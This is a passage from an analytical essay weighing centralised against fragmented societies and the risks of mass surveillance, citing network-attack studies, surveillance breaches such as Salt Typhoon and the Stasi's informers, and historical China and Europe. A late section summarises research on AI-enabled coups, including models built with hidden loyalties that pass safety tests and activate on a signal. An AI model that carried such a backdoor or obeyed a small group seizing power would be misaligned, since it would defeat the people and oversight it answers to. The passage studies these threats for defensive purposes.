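A hierarchy is therefore better if one bad project could be disastrous, and a polyarchy is better if missing a good one is the greater danger. If ten countries each have a 30 per cent chance of allowing an experiment that could destroy the world, the chance that at least one allows it is 97 per cent. Central control looks attractive in this case, but for an unusual vaccine idea it is better to have ten countries that could each approve it.

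A hierarchy in this sense differs from rule by one person. A ruler who decides alone and errs as often as each evaluator approves 30 per cent of bad projects, more than three times as many as the two-step hierarchy does. The second check adds nothing if junior officials approve whatever they think their superior wants.

Bostrom's "structured transparency" works like a hierarchy, because every party must approve each use. If three parties each independently approve 80 per cent of justified uses and 30 per cent of abusive ones, about 51 per cent of the justified uses and 3 per cent of the abusive ones will get all three approvals. This would prevent most abuse, but blocking almost half of the justified uses could be fatal in an emergency.

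Concentrated power also makes a society's fortunes more variable. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) compares leaders to managers who invest a society's wealth. If the managers are chosen at random from the same pool, the average result is the same whether one manages everything or a hundred manage a hundredth each. But if their results are independent, the society's results typically vary ten times as much around that average with one manager as with a hundred. A centralised society may get an unusually good ruler, such as Sah's example of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, but it may also get a very bad one, such as Idi Amin.

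Greater swings do lasting harm if a society can't easily recover once it falls below a certain level. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating drops so far that it can't afford to borrow, which damages its industry for years.

The choice of successors can make the swings even larger. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people appoint them. If one leader fills every post, a capable leader is likely to appoint many capable successors, and a poor leader many who also choose badly.

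Defenders of central rule can answer that a society with few powerful posts can choose carefully who fills them. For about two thousand years, imperial China examined candidates for its bureaucracy. Sah agrees that selection by merit is better than bribery, but notes that candidates learn to pass the test, and that tests change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. If a society has many leaders, some are likely to have abilities that nobody knew would be useful.

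### Networks with hubs

The calculations so far treat failure as an accident, but an enemy chooses where to strike. Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested the effect of this choice in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* by removing nodes (points) from simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one type of network, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links while a few hubs had a great many.

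In the scale-free network, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average number of steps between two nodes, because nearly all of the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled that number. The scale-free network broke into small fragments after an attacker had removed about 18 per cent of its nodes, starting with the largest hubs. The even network broke up at about 28 per cent, with little difference between random and deliberate removals.

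Real networks were more vulnerable. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. The network broke into fragments once it had lost about 3 per cent of its nodes, or fewer than 200 hubs. Some food webs have a similar weakness. According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, they can lose about 95 per cent of their species at random before they fragment, but only about 20 per cent if the best-connected species go first.

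A centralised society resembles a network with hubs, so it may survive many accidents and still be easy for an attacker to bring down. Years of reliable service would not reveal this weakness. If the 5 per cent risk in the ten-province example were estimated from past accidents, it would be far too low once somebody set out to destroy the centre, and a member of the apocalyptic residual would have a strong motive to do that.

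Defenders can respond by guarding the hubs, since protecting 200 important sites is cheaper than protecting 6,000 ordinary ones. But in the study by Albert and colleagues, every node has the same protection and none is repaired. Hubs are therefore most dangerous when attackers can defeat even strong protection, or when the damage spreads before anyone can restore the connection.

### Bad news that doesn't reach the top

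A central government can respond only to problems it hears about, and its officials may have reasons to hide them. Suppose a report of a failing dam has to go through five officials, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing it on. It reaches the top about a third of the time (0.8⁵). If officials fear blame and the chance drops to 50 per cent at each step, the report gets through about 3 per cent of the time.

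The ruler then learns very little from silence. If the chance of a crisis was initially 10 per cent, hearing nothing should lower the ruler's estimate to about 7 per cent in the first case but only to 9.7 per cent in the second. A ruler who takes silence as proof of safety will keep being surprised. Outside observers can be surprised too, and Taleb and Treverton say that Syria's calm before its civil war hid deep weaknesses.

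Officials may also keep bad news from other parts of the government that need it, as the Soviet military did after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. Sah argues that information is lost even when everyone is honest, because people can't pass on all the facts and nuances behind a judgement. Adding staff does not solve this problem, because each extra person can also change the message.

Surveillance might help here, because a ruler who can read the dam's sensors directly doesn't have to rely on officials who may distort the measurements to protect their careers. This is a good argument for monitoring dams, laboratories and disease outbreaks, but people may change their behaviour when they are watched. Helbing (2013), in *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*, predicts that people who can't trust their devices will reveal as little as possible, encrypt their data and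 lay false trails, which could make it easier for criminals to hide among them. If he is right, a government that collects more data could end up knowing less about its people, though he offers no measurements to support the prediction.

### Cremer and Kemp on dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp worry about "response risk", the dangers that people create when they try to prevent catastrophe. They argue that the study of existential risk is especially prone to it because of its dominant "techno-utopian approach". The aim of this approach is to secure an enormous, technologically advanced future, and failing to reach it also counts as a catastrophe. If so much value is at stake, almost any measure can seem justified.

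They expect fear of extinction to strengthen governments' old habit of misusing emergency powers, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". "When trying to centralise and extend state powers, fear is a powerful justification," they write. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such measures save time by removing a check (in Sah and Stiglitz's terms, they replace *p*² with *p*), which makes it easier for a bad decision to go ahead.

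Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's size and severity. This is suggestive, but governments may use more powers when they expect a disaster to be unusually hard to manage, and statistical controls cannot fully remove that problem.

Cremer and Kemp say there is "little to no evidence" that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The oversight board reached a similar conclusion about the NSA's telephone records, but took a more favourable view of Section 702. Cremer and Kemp also say that the main creators of catastrophic hazards "are often the very people who control the surveillance apparatus", meaning military-industrial complexes, large technology firms and powerful states. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's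 proposal, because freedom tags would monitor the public far more closely than they would monitor the institutions that build the most dangerous weapons.

They describe universal surveillance and policing as Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. They reply in a note that he published the idea in a policy journal, with implications for policymakers, and promoted it in a widely watched talk, so readers shouldn't treat it as an innocent thought experiment. A ruler looking for an excuse would probably ignore his caveats.

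They propose more democracy as a remedy. They cite work by Hong and Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse group of individually better problem-solvers, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to take. They also favour banning some dangerous technologies outright, and point to a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. But a worldwide ban can be a weakest-link problem. If one country's secret programme could kill billions, other countries need a way to detect and stop it, and citizens' assemblies can't do that alone.

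Cremer and Kemp worry mainly about the abuse of power, which is different from fragility. A cruel tyranny can be very stable, and a well-meaning central government can collapse after one bad decision.

### What a centre can pool and coordinate

The best reason to have a centre is to share resources between places that need them at different times. Suppose each of ten provinces has an independent 10 per cent chance of a failed harvest each year, and needs one store of grain if its harvest fails. For every province to be certain of surviving alone, they need ten stores in total. If they pool their grain, four stores are enough in all but about one year in 600. The provinces can spend the savings on hospitals or better dykes.

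Pooling depends on harvests failing independently, just as decentralised societies depend on independent failures to avoid total collapse. If a drought ruins all ten harvests at once, the four stores can feed only four provinces. The central authority may also lose or misuse the grain. If it does so in 5 per cent of years, at least one province will go without in about 3.4 per cent of years. That is far below the 65 per cent with no stores, but higher than if every province had a reliable store.

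A central authority can also solve the problem on Anarchia. No landowner gains by building a dyke higher than the lowest one, so they may all build low dykes because they expect the others to. The authority could require everyone to build to three metres, or tax the richer landowners to pay for a poor neighbour's dyke. Voluntary agreements might achieve the same, but one person who breaks them puts everybody in danger.

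Sah accepts that coordination has benefits but says that too much of it does harm, because each decision has to wait for others and messages get distorted as they are passed along. The delay does more harm when circumstances change quickly, especially if new technology leaves leaders less time to act. It therefore makes sense to coordinate the height of dykes, because one gap floods everyone, but to let each landowner decide what to plant behind them.

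Even strong critics of centralisation accept some division of this kind. Taleb and Treverton think that the military needs a single structure, and that the most resilient societies of earlier times were city-states protected by an empire. A centre can also provide many of these benefits without monitoring individuals. For example, it can run a shared grain store using reports of each province's harvest.

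## How monitoring systems are breached, captured and misused

A monitoring system can increase danger in four ways. Outsiders can break into it, a hostile government can take it over, constant surveillance can damage the society it is meant to protect, and the people in charge can use it to make their power permanent. Bostrom mentions several of these dangers himself, and the history of real systems gives some idea of how serious they are.

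### Wiretap systems at American telephone companies

American law requires telephone companies to help investigators tap a customer's line when a court approves. The companies therefore run systems that handle wiretap requests, and anyone who can read those requests learns whom the authorities are watching. A foreign intelligence agency could use the requests to find out which of its spies the Americans have discovered.

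Hackers linked to China copied some of this information, according to a November 2024 statement by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The hackers also stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The group, called Salt Typhoon, got into at least nine American telecoms companies, including the wiretap systems of several, and dozens of companies abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). China denies the accusations.

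In Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hack gave the Chinese group Salt Typhoon unprecedented access to records of whom Americans communicated with. Most of the people affected were in the Washington area. Similar records had done little to help the NSA find unknown plotters, but a foreign spy who already knows which officials matter can use them much more easily.

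Another FBI official explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. Even without a wiretap law, the companies would have kept call records to bill their customers, and hackers could have stolen them. Monitoring added to the harm by exposing information about people under surveillance. This added harm is hard to estimate because a spy who escapes after reading a wiretap request doesn't reveal why.

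*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for its release, argues that Congress could otherwise have imposed security standards in time to prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report for early scouting, but not to get into the networks. Still, withholding the report prevented public pressure to fix the weaknesses and did not stop China from using one of them.

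### Break-ins at the FBI

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its own systems, which holds the results of court-approved surveillance, such as lists of the numbers a suspect has dialled, and personal information about people under investigation. These details come from a notice to Congress quoted in the Associated Press' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). The FBI uses the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants, according to a source cited by Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*. Thomas (2026) reports in *FBI Warns Congress* that the intruders got in through an outside supplier and that the FBI classed the breach as a "major incident" under federal law. Several news outlets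 named China as the suspect.

In September a group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing FBI data that exposed analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (2026). In November President Trump acknowledged a hack of the FBI database that police across the country use to trace wanted or missing people and stolen property. The extent of the hack was still unclear when DiMolfetta wrote *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (2026).

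Bostrom's freedom tags would produce far more sensitive records and would have to stay secure for decades. If a system had a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one within twenty years. After three known incidents at the FBI in ten months, 5 per cent looks optimistic, although the FBI is an unusually attractive target and the September theft mainly exposed its staff. Unlike a stolen card number, a stolen record of where people have been and whom they have met cannot be replaced.

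A thief might also copy the software that flags suspicious activity. Plotters could then test plans against it until they found one it missed. In the easy-nukes case, the copy could also reveal how to build the bomb.

### Hacking tools that leaked from the NSA

Intelligence agencies that spy on computers collect tools for breaking into them. The NSA had such a tool for Windows and kept the flaw it exploited secret from Microsoft for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and other attackers soon built it into their own programs.

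In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. Hospitals and clinics in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. In June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

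Microsoft had released a patch in March, so many of the victims were organisations that hadn't installed it. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, those organisations would have had years to install a patch instead of weeks. Keeping the flaw secret gave the agency access to its targets' computers but left everyone else's exposed.

Ten billion dollars was about 0.01 per cent of world output that year, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But the leaked secret was a software flaw, which people could repair. An agency that watched for engineered pathogens might need to know exactly how to make them, and a leak of that knowledge could be much harder to survive.

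### Mexico City's cameras

In 2018, while the FBI was working on a case against the drug cartel of Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker, who had watched people going in and out of the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker obtained the official's call records and phone locations, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential informants and witnesses.

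The US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes the case. Its account relies on the FBI and the FBI's source, and gives no death toll. In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, Schneier concludes that people who build a surveillance system can't control who will use it. The Mexican authorities did lose control of their cameras, but his conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since most cameras are never used to help a murderer.

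A fair assessment would also count the crimes that the cameras prevented, but nobody seems to have done this for Mexico City. Cameras elsewhere have reduced theft more reliably than violence, so these could easily have prevented many thefts while helping to cause a few murders. The murders also did harm beyond the deaths, because potential witnesses who learn that a cartel can see whom they meet have a strong reason to stay silent.

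The same problem affects police work more widely. The inspector general's staff interviewed 79 FBI officials, spoke to two other intelligence agencies, and found that commercial technology had made it easier than ever for criminal groups and less sophisticated countries to expose FBI operations by combining camera footage, phone signals, payments, travel records and online activity. Some people at the FBI and CIA called the threat "existential". Close investigation of known suspects has a better record than bulk collection, but it often depends on informants and undercover officers, whom pervasive monitoring makes easier to find. Adding cameras could therefore make people less willing to help the police interpret what the cameras record.

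### Dutch population registers under German occupation

An invader can gain control of a monitoring system without breaching it, by taking over the country that runs it. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept unusually thorough population registers for ordinary administration, which included each person's religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered all Jews to register. Almost all did, and officials could check their names against the existing records. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

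The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Many people have blamed the registers, but historians disagree about how much of the difference the registers explain. The Netherlands had a civilian Nazi administration in which the SS was strong, whereas the German army governed Belgium. Many Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants who distrusted the authorities, and part of France remained unoccupied until November 1942. Large networks for hiding people also developed in the Netherlands only after many of the deportations.

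The sociologist Marnix Croes compared survival rates across Dutch municipalities. The rates varied widely even though the municipalities had similar registers, and he attributed much of the variation to how fiercely the local German police and their Dutch helpers hunted for people in hiding. His finding shows that the registers alone didn't determine who survived, but it doesn't rule out that they lowered survival everywhere. If good registers had lowered survival by 20 percentage points in every town, a comparison between towns would not reveal it, because every town had one.

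An occupier can also create a register. In Paris, French police compiled a card index of Jews within months of the German victory and later used it for mass arrests. Inherited records save an occupier time and make it harder for people to avoid registration. Both advantages would be far greater with a system that already tracked everyone's location.

The officials who first recorded religion were not planning a crime, and no study of how they used the registers in the 1930s would have revealed the danger. A monitoring system should therefore be judged by what the worst likely future government could do with it. If a country had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under such a government, it would have about a 39 per cent chance of doing so within fifty years.

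### What the Stasi's informers cost East Germany

East Germany provides better evidence of what monitoring can do to a society over time. By the 1980s its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one in 75 people. The informers kept their normal jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi aimed to discover opposition before it caused trouble.

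*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. A simple comparison between heavily and lightly monitored places would be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already unhappy or poor. Counties on both sides of a border had the same laws, all made by the government in East Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to monitor their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others.

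Even near a border, the Stasi might have recruited more informers in an unusually rebellious county. Lichter and colleagues therefore predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the other counties of its district. Suppose two neighbouring counties are alike, but one belongs to a district whose Stasi chief recruits heavily everywhere. That county's predicted share reflects the chief's policy but not any special reason to watch it.

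They then used a survey that first questioned East Germans in June 1990 and followed them for years. They assigned each person to the county where that person had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, regardless of later moves. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 per cent of a county's population on average, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent.

Lichter and colleagues report that one standard deviation more monitoring, about 1.4 extra informers per 1,000 people, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from more heavily monitored counties were less likely to become self-employed and less interested in politics. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the idea that people who distrust one another find it harder to do business. The journal version,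 *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), reached the same broad conclusions.

The method relies on the two sides of a border being alike apart from the Stasi. They probably mostly were, because the government had drawn the borders hurriedly and unsystematically in 1952, and the districts could not make laws and disappeared after reunification. The effects were larger where both sides had belonged to the same province before the Nazis came to power, so old cultural differences probably don't explain them. But a zealous Stasi chief may have worked alongside equally zealous party officials, whose decisions could have caused some of the damage.

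The study also can't separate the effects of monitoring from those of punishment. The state barred suspected opponents from university, blocked their promotions and made trouble for their families. Lichter and colleagues found that differences in education were a main cause of the economic effects, so monitoring without such punishments might do less economic harm. On the other hand, the study compares areas with more and less monitoring, so it leaves out any harm that fear of the Stasi did equally throughout the country. The comparison of Dutch towns has the same limitation.

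Freedom tags would not require people to inform on their friends, so they might do less harm to trust between neighbours, but they might do more harm to trust in the state, since everyone would have to wear a sign that the state suspects them. Losing either kind of trust could make attacks harder to stop. People who fear the police are less likely to call them, and the Japanese police took samples near an Aum Shinrikyo site because neighbours had complained of a smell.

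Lost trust could also make a society more fragile. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms from AI, including surveillance and the erosion of trust, could build up until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Nobody has shown this happening to a whole civilisation. Judging by the East German figures, the damage there seems to have been real but modest, and the eastern states recovered well enough to function as part of a democracy. The Stasi also failed at its main task of protecting the government, which fell in 1989 with almost no violence.

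### Whether repression creates more attackers

Ćirković fears that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later, she receives a message from a hostile alien civilisation and invites it to invade Earth.

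Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual in a similar way. Some people adopt a regime's contempt for life, while others conclude from their suffering that humanity deserves to perish. If governments respond to the threat with more surveillance and harsher policing, they may radicalise more people, which seems to justify still more surveillance.

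Whether this loop runs out of control depends on how many new extremists each round creates compared with the last. Suppose ten new extremists lead a government to tighten its controls, and the tighter controls create five more. If each later round also creates half as many as the one before, the total approaches twenty. If the first ten instead led to more than ten others, and later rounds grew at the same rate, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it.

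Even if the cycle of repression and new attackers eventually stops, it can cancel the benefits of monitoring. A system that catches half of all attackers does no good if repression doubles their number. One that catches 99 per cent makes things worse only if it increases their number more than a hundredfold. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is intrusive enough to make people hate it but catches few of the people it antagonises.

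Ćirković cites a novel and scholars of totalitarianism to support his claim that repression creates would-be mass killers, but he gives no figures on how many it has created. Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy, and millions of people have suffered under tyrannies without wanting to destroy the world. His claim is plausible for some attackers, but nobody knows how many. He also sees a reason for hope, because people who turned against a cruel regime may still have the moral sense that made them oppose it, so it could be easier to talk them out of violence.

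### Why rulers need other people

The worst misuse of a monitoring system would be to keep a tyranny in power for ever. No tyranny has managed this, and the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* examines why. Nazi Germany was defeated in war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and successors with less faith in the system took over. Caplan thinks contact with richer and freer countries helped weaken that faith.

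Caplan worries that new technology could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would expose doubters within the ruling party, and longer lives for leaders would postpone the problem of succession. A world government would leave no foreign army to defeat it and no freer country for its officials to envy. He guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His explanation of how totalitarian regimes end doesn't depend on that guess. North Korea is a partial counterexample to the explanation, since its ruling family has passed on power twice without loosening its control much.

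A tyrant also depends on the people who carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, describes two ways this restrains a government. First, rulers can't harm their police and soldiers, or the communities they come from, too badly, because the security forces might overthrow them or stand aside while others did. Second, individual officers can refuse an order.

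Suppose an illegal order requires the cooperation of 200 officers, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 per cent. If machines do most of the work and only five officers have to cooperate, that chance rises to about 90 per cent, even though each officer is as likely to expose the order as before.

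Replacing the 200 officers with 200 copies of one AI model would not restore these chances, because the copies would tend to make the same choice. If they all did, and the model had a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the order would succeed 98 per cent of the time. The same uniformity could help a free society if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, since it would then block them more effectively than 200 frightened officers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who can change its instructions.

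A regime that needs fewer people also lasts longer. If a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If machines reduce the yearly chance of falling to 0.5 per cent, its chance of lasting a century rises to 61 per cent. Its people also lose their usual means of resistance, because a strike does little harm to a ruler who can replace the strikers, and surveillance can identify protest organisers before a protest starts.

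### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is some evidence that monitoring already strengthens authoritarian rule. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and that unrest then declined.

Unrest might have declined anyway after a bad year, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a test. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but good weather led to a smaller rise in protest in places that had bought more facial recognition. This makes it more likely that the technology itself reduced protest. However, news reports of protests in China are incomplete, and officials who buy cameras may also become better at suppressing the news.

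They also found that companies with government contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers. In this case, spending on repression funded innovation that provided better tools for repression, although many economists had expected autocracies to discourage innovation. This cycle is a reason to doubt that economic pressure alone will make such governments less repressive. But the study covers local protests, and it doesn't show that facial recognition can save a government that has lost the support of its own officials.

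### How a small group could seize power with AI

People trying to seize power, like rulers who already hold it, could gain from depending on fewer others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to overthrow a government, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers.

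A head of state could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Loyal systems inside the government could help with surveillance, propaganda and the targeting of opponents long before any robots reached the army. A coup would then need few human supporters.

The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret by ordering an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. The systems could pass every safety test and act on that loyalty only once an army was using them. Researchers have already built demonstration models whose true goals stay hidden until a certain signal appears. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the greatest risk because they control how new models are made.

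A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's newest system and begin to use it for their own ends. They could ask it how to exploit gaps in a constitution, or use it to take control of military robots that a government had already deployed. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

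*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone might seize an automated army through hacking or through instructions that an insider has planted. The thefts from the FBI and the NSA involved information, but a similar break-in at an automated security force could give the intruder control of the force.

None of this has happened. Davidson and colleagues describe what becomes possible when a plot no longer needs many willing people, and they make no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize power. A universal monitoring system would increase the danger, because whoever captured it would know where every opponent was. It could also help expose a plot early, provided it monitored executives and generals as closely as everyone else.

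### Survival as a claim to power

A government can gain such a system without a coup if it persuades people that their survival depends on it. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raise this concern in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (2023). They object to making the protection of all humanity the aim of security policy, because humanity has no government or spokesperson of its own. The states and experts who claim to speak for it can therefore gain great power over people who never agreed to their plans.

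Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom. He reads Bostrom as proposing measures that would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat, which is a fair account of what Bostrom wrote. But somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and the evidence about a black ball would probably be secret. The officials with access to it would often be the ones who stood to gain power from a high estimate.

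### How the safeguards have fared

Bostrom's main safeguard is to divide control of the system among several independent parties. This can stop one official from abusing it, but hackers could still break in without any party's approval. To stop them, designers would have to split the data or the keys to it, so that no single key opened everything. If a hacker needed three keys and had an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each one in a given year, the chance of getting all three that year would be 0.1 per cent. If all three key holders used the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

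Outside oversight has worked when the overseers were independent and had access to secrets, as in the US privacy board's review of the NSA's telephone records. But a government that dislikes its overseers can often remove them, as the US government later did with most of that board's members.

Overseers can also find a problem without getting it fixed. The inspector general warned the FBI in December 2022 that its response to the tracking of its staff was "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI's director declared the threat a top-level risk, introduced basic training for all employees and assigned senior executives to look for weaknesses. In June 2025 the inspector general's staff reported that they had seen no evidence of the executives using a longer list of weaknesses that the FBI's counterintelligence division had already compiled, and made four more recommendations. DOJ OIG (2025) said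 in a press release that the FBI had agreed with all four, but according to the audit itself, the FBI neither agreed nor disagreed but promised to act.

The response to Salt Typhoon was weaker still. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, ruled that the wiretap law also obliges them to protect their systems from intruders. According to EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, civil society groups urged the commission to keep the ruling, but it withdrew it that November. Singh reports in *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (2026) that the US Treasury planned sanctions against Chinese intelligence bodies but dropped them to avoid harming relations with China. Singh adds that the telephone companies were slow to secure their networks because of the cost, which fits Manheim's point that companies have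 too little reason to pay for protection.

ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* describes suspected access to the email of congressional staff, discovered in December 2025. It also describes an earlier intrusion in which the hackers stayed hidden in National Guard networks for almost a year.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts search the models for secret loyalties. They say security measures should apply to a company's senior executives as well as outsiders. They also say that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should command enough of it to seize power. They would avoid a single central AI project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

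Most of these measures are too new to have a track record. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. They hope that some, such as technical limits built into the systems a government buys, would be harder for one person to remove. They also hope that leaders will support such limits while nobody yet knows who would benefit from a coup. Using several suppliers would help only if their models didn't share the same weakness.

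Nearly all of these safeguards also depend on a government that accepts some limits. In the occupied Netherlands, people who wanted to prevent the misuse of population records had to destroy them. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, but only about 15 per cent of the files burned, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed a building in The Hague that held copies of identity records. The raid killed about sixty people and came after most of the deportations had taken place.

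Deleting records early, or never collecting them, protects people even after a hostile government takes over, but it also loses any evidence of a plot that the records might have contained. Bostrom's standby system would reduce this conflict if it stored very little until an emergency, since an invader would find few old recordings. But the invader would still have the tags, cameras and trained officers, and could start using them the same day.

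## Centralised and fragmented societies in history

One government ruled the whole of China for a total of 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800. Western Europe is nearly as large, but after Rome no state ruled much of it for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states. Economists have used this contrast to study how central rule affects a society in good times and bad. Other evidence comes from China's worst famine, the lifespans of several hundred states and Europe's murder records, and some of it favours strong central government.

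### Peace and collapse in China and Europe

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, trace the contrast to the direction of outside threats. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where nomads lived on the Eurasian steppe. Europeans faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and Mongols from the east.

Their model treats a continent as a straight line with enemies at one end or both. An army is strongest at its state's capital and weakens with distance:

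strength at distance t = M − βt²

*M* is the state's military investment, and β measures how hard it is to fight far from the capital. The cost rises with the square of *M*.

Suppose the line is one unit long, β is 4, and stopping an invasion at the frontier takes a strength of 1. If there are enemies at both ends, an empire with its capital in the middle needs an *M* of 2, because its strength falls by 1 over the half unit to each frontier. This costs 4. Two states with capitals at their own frontiers need an *M* of only 1 each, at a total cost of 2. If the only enemy is at one end, the empire can move its capital there and pay 1 out of the whole continent's taxes, while a frontier state would have to pay 1 out of half of them. A severe threat from one side therefore bankrupts small states first, while threats from several sides are hardest on empires.

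China's emperors put their capitals near the dangerous northern frontier. Beijing and Changan, both close to it, were together the capital for 84 per cent of the years in which one government ruled China. Under the Han dynasty, only about 4 per cent of the population lived in the region around Changan.

Ko and colleagues tested the link between threats and unity in China with records of nomadic attacks from 220 BC to 1839. An extra attack lowered the chance of unity in the same decade by 1.2 percentage points but raised it by 1.96 points in the next. The net gain of 0.76 points is small, but unity tended to persist from one decade to the next, so the effect built up to 6.3 points in the long run, or 8.3 points by a second method. China averaged 2.5 attacks a decade, so the total effect could be large.

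In their model, an empire without rivals needs only enough soldiers to keep its subjects from rebelling, and it can win over some of them with low taxes instead. Competing states arm against one another, which is wasteful in peacetime but leaves more of the continent defended when outsiders attack.

The records broadly fit. In 1750 the Chinese state collected the equivalent of 11.8 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared with an average of 58 grams in Europe. China's population also grew faster in calm periods and fell further in crises. It shrank by roughly 30 million, or about a third, during the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century, and by up to a quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. Before 1750, five wars in China and two in Europe killed more than 5 million people each, although Europeans fought one another more often.

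Rare collapses can outweigh faster growth. Suppose one society grows by 0.3 per cent a year but loses a third of its people every two centuries, while another grows half as fast and never collapses. After 200 years, the first has grown by 21 per cent overall and the second by 35 per cent. Ko and colleagues suspect that collapses also held back Chinese technology, because much practical knowledge died with the people who had it.

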